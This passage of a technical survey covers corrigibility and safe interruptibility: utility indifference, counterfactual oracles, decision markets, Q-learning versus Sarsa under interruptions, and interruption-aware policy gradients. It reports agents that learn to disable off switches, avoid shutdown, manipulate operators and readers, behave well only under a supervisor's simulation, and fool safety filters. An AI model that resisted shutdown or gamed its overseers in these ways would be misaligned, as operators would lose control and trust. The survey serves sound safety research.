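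The averaging argument extends the result to optimal stochastic policies. An optimal mixture of whole policies contains only optimal deterministic policies, so it is obedient if $k$ is large enough to make all of those obedient. A policy that randomizes independently at the two decisions is equivalent to some mixture of whole policies, so the result covers it too. The result doesn't cover a softmax policy, which still refuses occasionally however large $k$ is.

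### Simulating the intervention with a die

In Taylor's version, a hidden die roll carries out the intervention. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, a mechanism stops the button from going down. With probability $\varepsilon$, another mechanism pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die, and its utility is

$$U=q\,\mathbb{1}[\text{blocked}]\,U_a+(1-q)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{forced}]\,U_b,$$

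where $U_a$ is the normal goal, $U_b$ is the goal after a press, and $q$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The agent can't influence the die, so conditioning on the roll gives the same answer as intervening on the button. Both outcomes also have positive probability whatever the agent does, even if its policy is deterministic.

Taylor identified two faults, taking $q=1/2$. The agent optimizes only for runs in which a mechanism overrides whatever people do to the button, so it acts as if pushing the button had no effect. It also makes losing bets. Suppose a person is pushing the button, and someone offers the agent 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the button goes down. The agent sells, because the button goes down in half of the runs it considers. But the button nearly always works, so the agent loses about 0.40 per ticket.

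The other, more dangerous fault is that the agent has a reason to manipulate people beforehand so that they won't resist if the button fails. People who press the button and see it fail may try to stop the agent by force. Such failures are very rare, but half of the agent's score comes from runs with a blocked button. Telling people not to react to a failed button would remove the reason to manipulate them, but Taylor called this "both brittle and unrealistic". Both faults come from ignoring the runs that make up most of the actual probability.

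### Events the agent cannot rig

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, treat such random events more generally. Their policies are stochastic from the start, giving a distribution over actions for each history of observations and actions. They describe an event $X$ by an indicator $I_X$, the probability that $X$ happened given the complete history. The event is *unriggable* if its expected indicator is the same under every policy:

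$$I_X^{\pi}(h)=I_X^{\pi'}(h)\quad\text{for every history } h \text{ and all policies } \pi,\pi'.$$

Checking deterministic policies is enough, because a stochastic policy's expectation is an average of the expectations of deterministic policies. The stop signal is riggable because the agent can lower the signal's probability from 1/2 to 0 by taking the detour. A coin toss is unriggable if the operators toss the coin out of the agent's reach.

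The running example is a robot at a concert. Half the people who arrive are adults, and each person's appearance matches their true age group with probability 2/3. The robot can give a wristband, withhold one, or ask for ID, which reduces its reward by 1. If it doesn't ask, a human checks the person's ID 1% of the time, corrects any mistake, and deducts 1 from the robot's reward. Later the robot gains 1 for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

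If the robot gives wristbands only to people who look adult, it earns 149/300 per person, about 0.50. If it gives one to everybody, it earns 0.99, because the human check catches a minor only once in 200 arrivals. The robot therefore gives everybody a wristband to sell more drinks. Armstrong and O'Rourke present several ways to stop this.

With a **policy counterfactual**, the drink reward depends on whether the person *would* have a wristband if the robot had followed a default policy of always checking ID. That is equivalent to whether the person is an adult, which the robot can't change. For someone who looks adult, a drink is worth about $2/3-1/3=1/3$. The robot now gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. The default policy would earn −1 per person, but it doesn't have to be good because the robot never follows it.

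The default policy can also be stochastic. The calculation keeps what the robot has learned about the starting state and averages over fresh random draws for everything after it. In the terms used earlier for language models, it resamples the noise instead of replaying it, so the designer doesn't need to specify how the noise carries over.

The drawback is a loss of human control. The robot treats a wristband only as evidence of age, even when a human adds or removes it. With a stop button built this way, the robot would respond to whether people would have pressed it under the default policy, not to whether they press it now.

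Under the **causal counterfactual**, the robot's choice still depends on the real wristband. Serving a drink scores +1 for an adult and −1 for a minor, but only if a human checked the person's ID. The robot can't influence who gets checked, and it doesn't know who was unless it receives a fine. If a person has a wristband, they must be an adult if they were checked, so the robot serves the drink. If they have no wristband, they must be a minor if they were checked, so it doesn't.

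In general, the method replaces $X$ and its opposite with two unriggable events, $Y_1$ and $Y_0$. Neither may ever be more probable than the outcome it stands for would be under the policy least favorable to that outcome:

$$I_{Y_1}(h)\le\min_\pi I_X^\pi(h),\qquad I_{Y_0}(h)\le\min_\pi\big(1-I_X^\pi(h)\big).$$

Each event must also be independent of the reward it multiplies, and at least one event must remain possible after every history. If the robot could find out that no human had checked, nothing it did afterwards would affect the value of its objective.

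**Effective disbelief.** To make an agent act as if an unriggable event $Z$ could not happen, the designer pays it a constant $c$ whenever $Z$ happens. Its expected reward is then

$$c\,P(Z\mid h)+P(\text{not }Z\mid h)\;\mathbb{E}[R\mid\text{not }Z,h].$$

The agent can't change the two probabilities, so it maximizes the last factor, as it would if it were certain that $Z$ would not happen. A robot that receives its rewards only when a human checks ID behaves as if a human always checked, and hands out wristbands honestly.

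This fails for riggable events. Suppose the designer of the stop-signal task gives the agent a fixed reward $c$ whenever a signal comes. The direct route is then worth $c/2+5$ and the detour is worth 9, so the agent disables the signal if $c$ is below 8. If $c$ is above 10, the agent prefers more signals. Utility indifference avoids both errors by adjusting the reward to the agent's action. This adjustment requires averages that may not exist.

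How rarely the human checks affects a softmax policy but not an exact maximizer, because multiplying every reward by the same small number shrinks the differences between rewards without changing their ranking. Under the causal counterfactual, serving an adult-looking person with a wristband is worth 2/299, or 0.0067, where the original reward was 1. At temperature 1, a robot choosing between serving and not serving would serve 50.2% of the time, compared with 73.1% under the original reward. Multiplying the drink reward by 100 raises this to 66%.

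### Oracles that assume nobody reads the answer

An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, can still affect the world through its answers. If it is rewarded for accuracy, it may choose a self-fulfilling prediction or one that manipulates its readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

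With a small probability, an erasure event $E$ hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value $F$, such as a company's profit, and scores the answer $o$. In all other runs the oracle receives 0 and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. With a squared-error score, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\mathbb{1}_E\,(F-o)^2\big]=-P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big[(F-o)^2\mid E\big],$$

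and the best answer is $o=\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$. Since nobody reads the answer in those runs, $F$ can't depend on it, and manipulation earns nothing. The guarantee depends on the scoring system being impossible to manipulate.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would make 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a prediction. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if a company would have made 6, publishing a prediction of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased, but not when they were published. It couldn't reach zero in both cases, because a network that predicts the unread profits perfectly has a mean squared error of about 19 on the published ones. To be right about the company in the example after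 publication, the network would have had to predict 10.5, since $0.7\cdot6+0.6\cdot10.5=10.5$.

The erasure probability must be above zero and out of the oracle's control. At exactly zero, every answer earns the same and $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$ has no value. Any positive probability gives an exact maximizer the right incentive, but a small one has costs:

- The oracle learns only from erased runs. At 1%, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions.
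- The score has less influence on an agent that randomizes. With erasure probability $p$, a softmax oracle at temperature $\tau$ gives answers that follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{\tau/2p}$. At $\tau=1$ this is 0.7 for $p=1$ and 7.1 for $p=0.01$, a large error when profits range from 0 to 25. Dividing the score by $p$ removes the problem.

A larger probability of erasure also means that users lose more answers. They can't recover a lost answer by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's prediction might account for this and describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

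Holtman describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the agent's planning world. Users then never lose an answer, but there are no real erased runs to check the predictions against, so the agent has to rely entirely on its model of what happens when nobody reads the answer.

Even with real erasures, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment will work has a reason to be accurate only if people test the treatment when the answer is erased. This problem is common for questions about the consequences of a choice, because people usually test only the option they choose.

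### Forecasts about actions nobody takes

Suppose a company asks experts how likely solar and wind investments are to make a profit, and then picks the one that looks better. Nobody will learn how the other would have done. Othman and Sandholm observed in 2010 that an expert can exploit this. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) works out an example.

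In a decision market, experts revise a public forecast one after another, and each earns a score for improving on the previous version. Suppose the current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports these beliefs, the company picks wind, and the expert scores 0 because the forecast for wind didn't change. If the expert corrects solar but also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar. The expert then earns 2/9 for the correction, and the company never tries wind, so the lie about it goes untested.

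Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring method gives strict incentives for honesty in a decision market unless the decision maker gives every action a positive probability. Suppose some action has probability zero, and two experts disagree only about that action. Any given report then has the same expected score for one expert as for the other, so the same reports are best for both. Because their honest reports differ, honesty can't be the only best choice for each of them.

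Positive probabilities are also sufficient, if the decision maker divides each score by the probability of the action taken. Let $R(a)$ be the probability of action $a$, $Q(a,\omega)$ the expert's belief that $a$ leads to outcome $\omega$, and $S(P(a),\omega)$ an ordinary score for the forecast $P(a)$, one that honesty alone maximizes when the outcome is certain to be seen. The expected score is

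$$\sum_a R(a)\sum_\omega Q(a,\omega)\,\frac{S(P(a),\omega)}{R(a)}=\sum_a\sum_\omega Q(a,\omega)\,S(P(a),\omega).$$

The probabilities cancel, so the expert expects the same score as if the company tried every action, and can't gain by influencing which one it takes. If $R(a)$ were zero for some action, that action's term would be missing from the sum.

Suppose the company in the example picks the better-looking investment 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Under the quadratic score that Chen and colleagues use, an expert who believes wind has a 2/5 chance but claims it has none loses 8/25 in expectation.

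| Expert's report | Company always picks the better-looking option | Company picks it 99% of the time and divides the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 |
| Honest about solar, "wind has no chance" | 2/9 ≈ 0.22 | 2/9 − 8/25 ≈ −0.10 |

However, the company must sometimes choose a bad action. If an action costs 100 and has probability 0.01, it costs 1 per decision on average. When the company takes that action, it multiplies the scores of forecasts about the action by 100. An expert whose forecast deserves a score of 1 therefore receives 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, so the average is 1 but the standard deviation is about 10. Lowering the probability to 0.0001 cuts the average cost to 0.01 but raises the multiplier to 10,000. Each test of the action still costs 100, and the company waits 100 times as long for one on average.

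Some actions are too bad to take even once. A person may also be unable to commit to a disastrous action after drawing it at random, and experts who expect the person to back out lose their reason to be honest about that action. Giving every action a positive probability conflicts directly with corrigibility, because if "refuse shutdown" is one of the actions, the policy violates obedience.

The same issue affects the corrigibility transformation, in which Hudson rewards an agent according to the predicted value of *refusing* updates. Once the agent has been trained to accept every update, there are no more refusals to test the prediction against. Operators could get similar evidence by withdrawing a small random share of their requests and letting the agent carry on. The randomness would then come from the world instead of the agent, as it does with Taylor's die.

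Other designs avoid deliberate bad choices by using a substitute for the missing outcome or a different source of uncertainty. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast observable proxies for each action's consequences, so their scores no longer depend on the decision. In *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), experts report at the same time without seeing one another's reports. The rule that turns reports into a decision is deterministic, but no expert can tell which decision will result, so every decision is possible from each expert's point of view.

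### Competing forecasters

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) makes two or more forecasters compete so that the decision maker can choose the best action deterministically. Each forecaster's payoff is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others, so the payoffs always sum to zero. The decision maker believes the most favorable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

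Suppose two forecasters both know that solar has a 1/3 chance of profit and wind has a 2/5 chance. If one claims that wind has no chance, the other can report 2/5. The decision maker believes the higher figure and picks wind, and the liar loses 8/25 to the honest forecaster. If one claims that solar has a 2/3 chance, the decision maker picks solar, and the liar loses 2/9 to a rival who reported 1/3. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the decision toward an easily predicted action, because that helps the rival's score just as much.

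Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the decision maker takes the truly best action and all forecasts about that action are honest. He also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

The incentive to forecast honestly is weaker for actions that aren't chosen. Nobody scores those forecasts, so honesty is merely no worse than lying. A large lie about an action is still risky, because a rival could exaggerate that action's value just enough to get it chosen, and then win with the less inaccurate forecast.

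If the decision maker needs accurate forecasts for several actions, it can randomize only among those it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Under mild conditions on how it randomizes, forecasters then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of these actions, and catastrophic actions keep probability zero. For safety, this improves on Chen and colleagues' requirement.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, training models on a reward they could increase by influencing the decision. Models trained without competition became the most accurate about whichever action was taken, but they were less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's utility stopped rising early. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's utility both kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that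 a model had already learned. The simulated decision maker used a softmax rule, so these experiments support the randomized version of the method but don't test the deterministic one. The theorems also assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters won't.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about its own program can run into trouble even when no experts or operators are involved. In the "five-and-ten" problem, the agent can choose either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of what each choice would earn and takes the bill with the higher proved payoff. Let $S$ be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0."

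1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of $S$. It then takes the 5.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of $S$ is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10. In ordinary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half is true as well.

So if $S$ has a proof that the agent finds, $S$ is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$" can also prove $S$. If the agent's system can carry out the three steps, a proof of $S$ exists, and an agent that finds it before a more sensible proof will take the \$5 bill. The agent has proved nothing false, but the absurd claim about the \$10 bill is true only because the agent never takes it, much as any number is compatible with an average over no cases.

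The usual remedy is rare random exploration. If the agent picks a bill at random 1% of the time, it takes each with probability at least 0.005, so it can't prove that it will leave the 10. The average payoff given that it takes the 10 is now defined and equals $10. Randomly picking the 5 costs the agent an average of 2.5 cents per round.

A known fault of exploration is that the agent must sometimes do things it has good reason to think are terrible. If it explores between accepting and refusing shutdown at this rate, it refuses one request in 200.

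Exploratory actions may also have different outcomes from deliberate ones. In the troll bridge example, a troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses it to explore. An agent that crosses only when exploring sees every crossing end badly and concludes that it should never cross, although a deliberate crossing would be safe.

A similar error arises when an agent faces a copy of itself. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. Both normally defect, but 1% of the time each independently explores by choosing one of the two actions with equal probability. When one copy cooperates, the other almost always defects, so cooperating appears to be worth 0.015 and defecting 1.02. If the copies shared a single random draw, they would always choose the same action, and the values would be 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.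 Exploration therefore gives every action a value, but that value depends on how the designer generates the randomness.

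## Training an agent that explores and is interrupted

An agent that learns by trial and error estimates the value of each action from experience. Stop signals change that experience and can teach the agent to take the detour, as in the stop-signal task. Some learning rules avoid this error. They differ from the others in which future actions they assume when estimating the value of the current one.

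### Exploration and two learning rules

Many learners keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the expected discounted total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A learner that always takes the highest-rated action might never discover a better one, so learners must also explore. Under the ε-greedy rule, a learner picks uniformly at random among all actions with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the highest-rated one.

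Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ brought reward $r$ and led to state $s'$. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, then move $Q(s,a)$ part of the way toward a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}}).$$

Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best-rated action next, so it learns the value of the best policy even while the agent follows another one. Sarsa uses $a_{\text{next}}$, the action the agent took next, so it learns the value of the policy the agent follows, including its exploratory mistakes. Q-learning is therefore called off-policy and Sarsa on-policy. Without interruptions, both find the best policy if exploration fades slowly enough.

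Now suppose operators nearly always force the agent to shut down when a signal comes. After a signal, continuing is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 0. Q-learning uses the larger value, so it values the direct route at 10 and takes it. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken after a signal, which is usually shutting down. It values the direct route at about 5 and takes the detour, which is worth 9.

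### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) developed a theory of this difference. In one of its examples, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in. As an unintended result, the robot learns to stay inside.

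They model an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the world. After history $h$, a function $I(h)$ between 0 and 1 indicates whether to interrupt the agent. An interrupted agent follows a separate policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "stop moving". The interruption operator combines this with the agent's base policy $\pi$:

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a\mid h)=\theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid h)+\big(1-\theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

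The result is usually a stochastic policy with a fresh draw at each step, even if both of its parts are deterministic. The number $\theta_t$ is a property of the agent. It is the probability that the agent responds once someone has pressed the button, so the agent ignores a press with probability $1-\theta_t$.

A base policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, some sequence $\theta_t$ that rises to 1 gives

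$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{\pi^*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\Big]=0$$

with probability one. Here $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, the histories $h_t$ come from the interrupted agent, and both values assume no further interruptions. A weaker version requires only that the average difference over time goes to zero. In the long run, then, the agent must choose as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

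A safely interruptible agent isn't necessarily obedient. In the stop-signal task, Q-learning assigns a value of 10 to continuing after a signal and 0 to shutting down, so the agent would ignore every signal if the operators stopped overriding it. The definition also allows any choice among equally good policies. If the detour doesn't reduce the agent's reward, an agent that always takes it is still optimal, and therefore safely interruptible.

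### A two-state counterexample

Orseau and Armstrong show with a small example that the best response to interruptions can be to avoid them. The discount factor is 0.5.

| State | Action *a* | Action *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earns 1, leads to state 2 | Earns 0.9, stays in state 1 |
| 2 | Earns 1, stays in state 2 | Earns 0, returns to state 1 |

In state 2, an interruption forces the agent to take $b$ with probability $\theta$. Nobody interrupts it in state 1.

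Without interruptions, the best policy always takes $a$ and is worth $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$. With interruptions, the values of the two states under this policy satisfy

$$V_1=1+\tfrac12V_2,\qquad V_2=(1-\theta)\big(1+\tfrac12V_2\big)+\theta\cdot\tfrac12V_1,$$

which gives $V_1=4/(2+\theta)$. Orseau and Armstrong use a simpler bound, which puts the value below 1.75 once $\theta$ is at least 0.5. The exact value at $\theta=0.5$ is 1.6. An agent that stays in state 1 and always takes $b$ earns $0.9/(1-0.5)=1.8$, and nobody ever interrupts it. Avoiding interruptions therefore pays as soon as $\theta$ exceeds 2/9. An agent that learns to do so falls 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum at every step, so it fails even the weak version of the definition.

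When $\theta$ is close to 1, the algorithms learn these values for the two actions in state 1:

| Algorithm | Value of *a* | Value of *b* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | *a* |
| Sarsa | 1.45 | 1.8 | *b* |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 1.9 | *a* |

Q-learning values state 2 by its best action, $a$, even though the agent rarely gets to take it, while Sarsa values state 2 mainly by the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong's fix, Safe Sarsa, replaces $a_{\text{next}}$ in the target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy at $s'$, whatever the agent was forced to do there. The update still uses the real reward and next state.

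"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are safely interruptible under the usual conditions for convergence. The environment must be an MDP with bounded rewards and finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace, and exploration must fade while the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

### Why interruptions must sometimes fail

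The last condition requires that the agent explore randomly and that interruptions sometimes randomly fail to take effect. If $\theta$ were exactly 1 in the two-state example, the agent would never take $a$ in state 2, so it would never update its estimate for that action. If that estimate started at 0, Q-learning would end up with the same values as Sarsa, 1.45 and 1.8, and the agent would avoid state 2.

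But $\theta$ must also approach 1, or the operators would never gain reliable control. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules does both. On the $n$th visit to a state,

$$\varepsilon=\frac{c}{\sqrt n},\qquad \theta=1-\frac{c'}{\sqrt n},$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants above 0 and at most 1. With $m$ available actions, the agent takes any given one on that visit with probability at least

$$\frac1m\cdot\varepsilon\,(1-\theta)=\frac{cc'}{m\,n}.$$

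The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is infinite, so the agent tries the action infinitely often.

Exploration under this schedule is slow. Take $c=c'=1$, two actions, and an operator who presses the button on every visit. Over a million visits, the schedule guarantees only about 7 tries of a given action on average, while the agent ignores about 2,000 presses. The number of ignored presses grows without limit, although their share goes to zero. A faster schedule can't prevent this unlimited growth in the worst case, because an agent that ignored only finitely many presses could try the blocked action only finitely often. With such an operator, the learning guarantee is therefore incompatible with obedience with probability one. Real operators don't interrupt at every opportunity. If they sometimes leave the agent alone in the same state, it can gain the missing experience without ignoring any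 presses, provided the learner doesn't treat a pressed button as a separate state.

### What the theorems leave out

The definition concerns only the agent's behavior in the limit, so an agent could avoid interruptions for its first billion steps and still satisfy it. Orseau and Armstrong study learning agents because an agent may have to keep adapting to a changing environment, but their proofs assume a fixed one. If the environment keeps changing, the agent's behavior may never converge.

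The result also extends beyond MDPs to an idealized agent that no computer could run. The agent searches a list of all computable deterministic environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen. With a probability that falls roughly as $1/\sqrt t$, it begins about $\log t$ steps of random actions. With $\theta_t=1-1/\log(t+1)$, it is safely interruptible in the weak sense. The agent's own policy is stochastic, but the theorem covers only deterministic environments. The proof relies on permanently ruling out a model after a single wrong prediction, which the agent could rarely do in a stochastic environment.

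### Other changes to an agent's actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) generalizes interruptions to any difference between the action a policy selects and the action the agent performs. Its *modified-action MDP* adds to an ordinary MDP a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that the agent performs $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. This function can depend on the whole policy, so it can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent before letting it act.

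They prove that Q-learning converges to the best policy for the unmodified MDP, provided the agent keeps visiting every state and action. Virtual Sarsa, their name for the rule behind Safe Sarsa, also converges to that policy. Ordinary Sarsa, if it converges, accounts for modifications at later steps but not at the present one. Black-box policy search tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn more reward, so it accounts for every modification. Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict whether it ignores modifications, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores them.

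In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent chooses between doing a task in reality and doing it in a simulation, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In reality, it gets a reward of 2 for completing the task and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, it gets 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting the flaw. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the run, with a penalty of 3. Langlois and Everitt also trained agents on a grid with an off switch, and on another where drinking whisky brings a small reward but makes later actions erratic.

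| Algorithm | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky | Behavior under the supervisor | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Chooses reality, tries to exploit everywhere | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation, tries to exploit everywhere | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies (policy search) | Yes | No | Chooses reality, exploits only there | 2.7 |

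Under the stated rewards, an agent that always completed the task honestly would earn an average of 1.8. Policy search earns more by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Q-learning earns the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because the supervisor can see its attempts to exploit the flaw.

The whisky column shows the drawback of ignoring modifications, since an agent that disregards interruptions also disregards damage to itself. A designer can sometimes get the agent to handle both correctly by choosing which action the training data records. Q-learning ignores a modification if the data records the action the agent *performed*, but treats it as part of the world and adapts to it if the data records the action the agent *selected*.

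Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) encountered this in practice in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Their off-switch grid works like the stop-signal task, with a button that disables the interruption. They trained Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and A2C, a policy-gradient method. A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions. Rainbow's result depended on a small code change that made it learn from the forced action, "up", instead of the action it had selected, "left".

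### Several agents learning together

Interrupting one agent can also affect what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often brakes by hand, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely so that Adam, though still able to brake, is afraid to do so.

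When several agents learn at once, there may be no single optimal policy to converge to. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore replace the optimality requirement with two others. The agents must try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often. The distribution of each update, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action, must also not depend on $\theta$.

Q-learners can satisfy both if they see everyone's actions, but those that see only their own fail even in a simple game where two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 and interruptions also push it toward 1. When the first agent plays 0, it earns a reward only if the second explores, picks 0 and is not interrupted, which has probability $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$, so what the first agent learns about playing 0 depends on $\theta$.

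The proposed repair tells every agent at each step whether any agent was interrupted, and discards the steps where one was. This works in the paper's model because, once the state and everyone's actions are fixed, an interruption carries no further information about the outcome. Discarding data isn't safe in general. Suppose the direct route of the stop-signal task fails half the time and then earns nothing, and the operators stop exactly those runs. The remaining runs average 10, but an uninterrupted agent would average 5.

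### Policy gradients and language models

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible. The question matters because developers train language models with policy gradients, which adjust a policy's probabilities directly. The basic method estimates

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $G_t$ is the reward the agent actually earned from step $t$ onward. Actions that high rewards followed become more likely.

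If a stop ends a run early, the lost reward lowers the return $G_t$ for every earlier action. In the stop-signal task, an agent that takes the direct route with probability $q$ and accepts every signal has value $9-4q$. The gradient in $q$ is −4, so training pushes the agent toward the detour, as it did with A2C. Training pushes a language model in the same way if its environment halts some runs and scores them as failures.

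The nearest recent answer concerns helpful interventions. In *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) let a language model override a learning robot's actions, using a mixture of two policies like the one in the interruption operator. They note that policy-gradient methods typically mask interrupted steps, leaving them out of the gradient. Masking doesn't solve the problem here because the agent chooses its route before the signal, so that choice isn't masked and its $G_t$ still includes the loss from the stop.

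Ma and colleagues instead use soft actor-critic, an off-policy method in which a separate network, the critic, estimates the value of actions. When their critic estimates future value, it averages over the agent's own policy rather than the supervisor's, the same choice that fixes Sarsa. However, their convergence theorem assumes that the policy resulting from the supervisor's overrides does at least as well as the agent's own in every state. Shutdown usually violates this assumption because it lowers the task reward.

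Another possible repair is to reweight the data. Suppose the operators' override takes effect after 90% of signals, and the agent would otherwise always continue. Giving the remaining 10% a weight of 10, and the overridden runs a weight of 0, makes the average for the direct route

$$\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\,(0.1\cdot10\cdot10)=10,$$

as if no override existed. The weight is $1/(1-\theta)$ for each signal, so it grows without limit as control becomes reliable. After three signals in one run it is already 1,000, and the estimates become very noisy. At $\theta=1$ there is nothing left to reweight.

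These repairs could make a policy-gradient agent indifferent to interruptions, but there is still no general theorem like the one for Q-learning. The agent would also learn that continuing after a signal is worth 10. That is acceptable for a robot whose operators can reliably interrupt it, but a bad thing to teach a language model that must itself decide whether to comply. Hudson's transformation uses the same value to rank routes, but adds a bonus for accepting.

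Work on robots that filter out unsafe actions offers related advice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the action the robot performs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that training on the safe action helped when the filter moved an unsafe action to a nearby safe one, but hurt when the filter substituted a different action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) explains one way that moving actions to nearby safe ones distorts the gradient. Many unsafe actions map to the same safe action and earn the same reward, so the gradient doesn't indicate which of them was closer to safety.

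Some developers train robots to avoid interventions, treating each one as a sign of a mistake. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how this can fail. In a lunar-lander simulation, the supervisor triggers an emergency stop if the craft descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. Their alternative method also penalizes departures from an earlier policy with some knowledge of the task, and the agent trained this way completed the landing. Both methods give the agent a reason to avoid being stopped, which is the opposite of what safe interruptibility requires.

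Developers can also change the feedback instead of the update rule. In *Parenting* (2019), a person compared short clips of an agent's behavior and never favored one in which it evaded interruption. After 50 such queries in the off-switch grid, the agent's top-ranked policy didn't press the button in any of 100 trials. The test didn't measure how often an agent that samples its actions would press the button.

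Evidence about language models is less direct. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that models with more training from human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. The finding is based on answers to questionnaires, so it doesn't show that interruptions during training caused the preference.

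### When exploration breaks the stop mechanism

Holtman lists "unsafe exploration" among the ways his counterfactual planner could fail. A random action may move the agent's machinery in a way that damages a safety interlock, even though the agent has no incentive to damage it.

Small exploration rates don't remove this risk. Suppose an agent works next to its stop button, one of its four actions breaks the button, and $\varepsilon=0.01$. The agent then has a 0.0025 probability of breaking the button at each step, and a 92% chance of breaking it within 1,000 steps. The theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to try this action infinitely often. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't apply if the damage is permanent.

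Leike and colleagues observed the same kind of failure in a grid where a robot must never touch water. Both agents learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training.

One remedy is to filter out dangerous actions during exploration, but this requires knowing which actions are dangerous. An agent can also learn to evade the filter. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends building shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. This makes exploratory actions less likely to reach the shutdown mechanisms.

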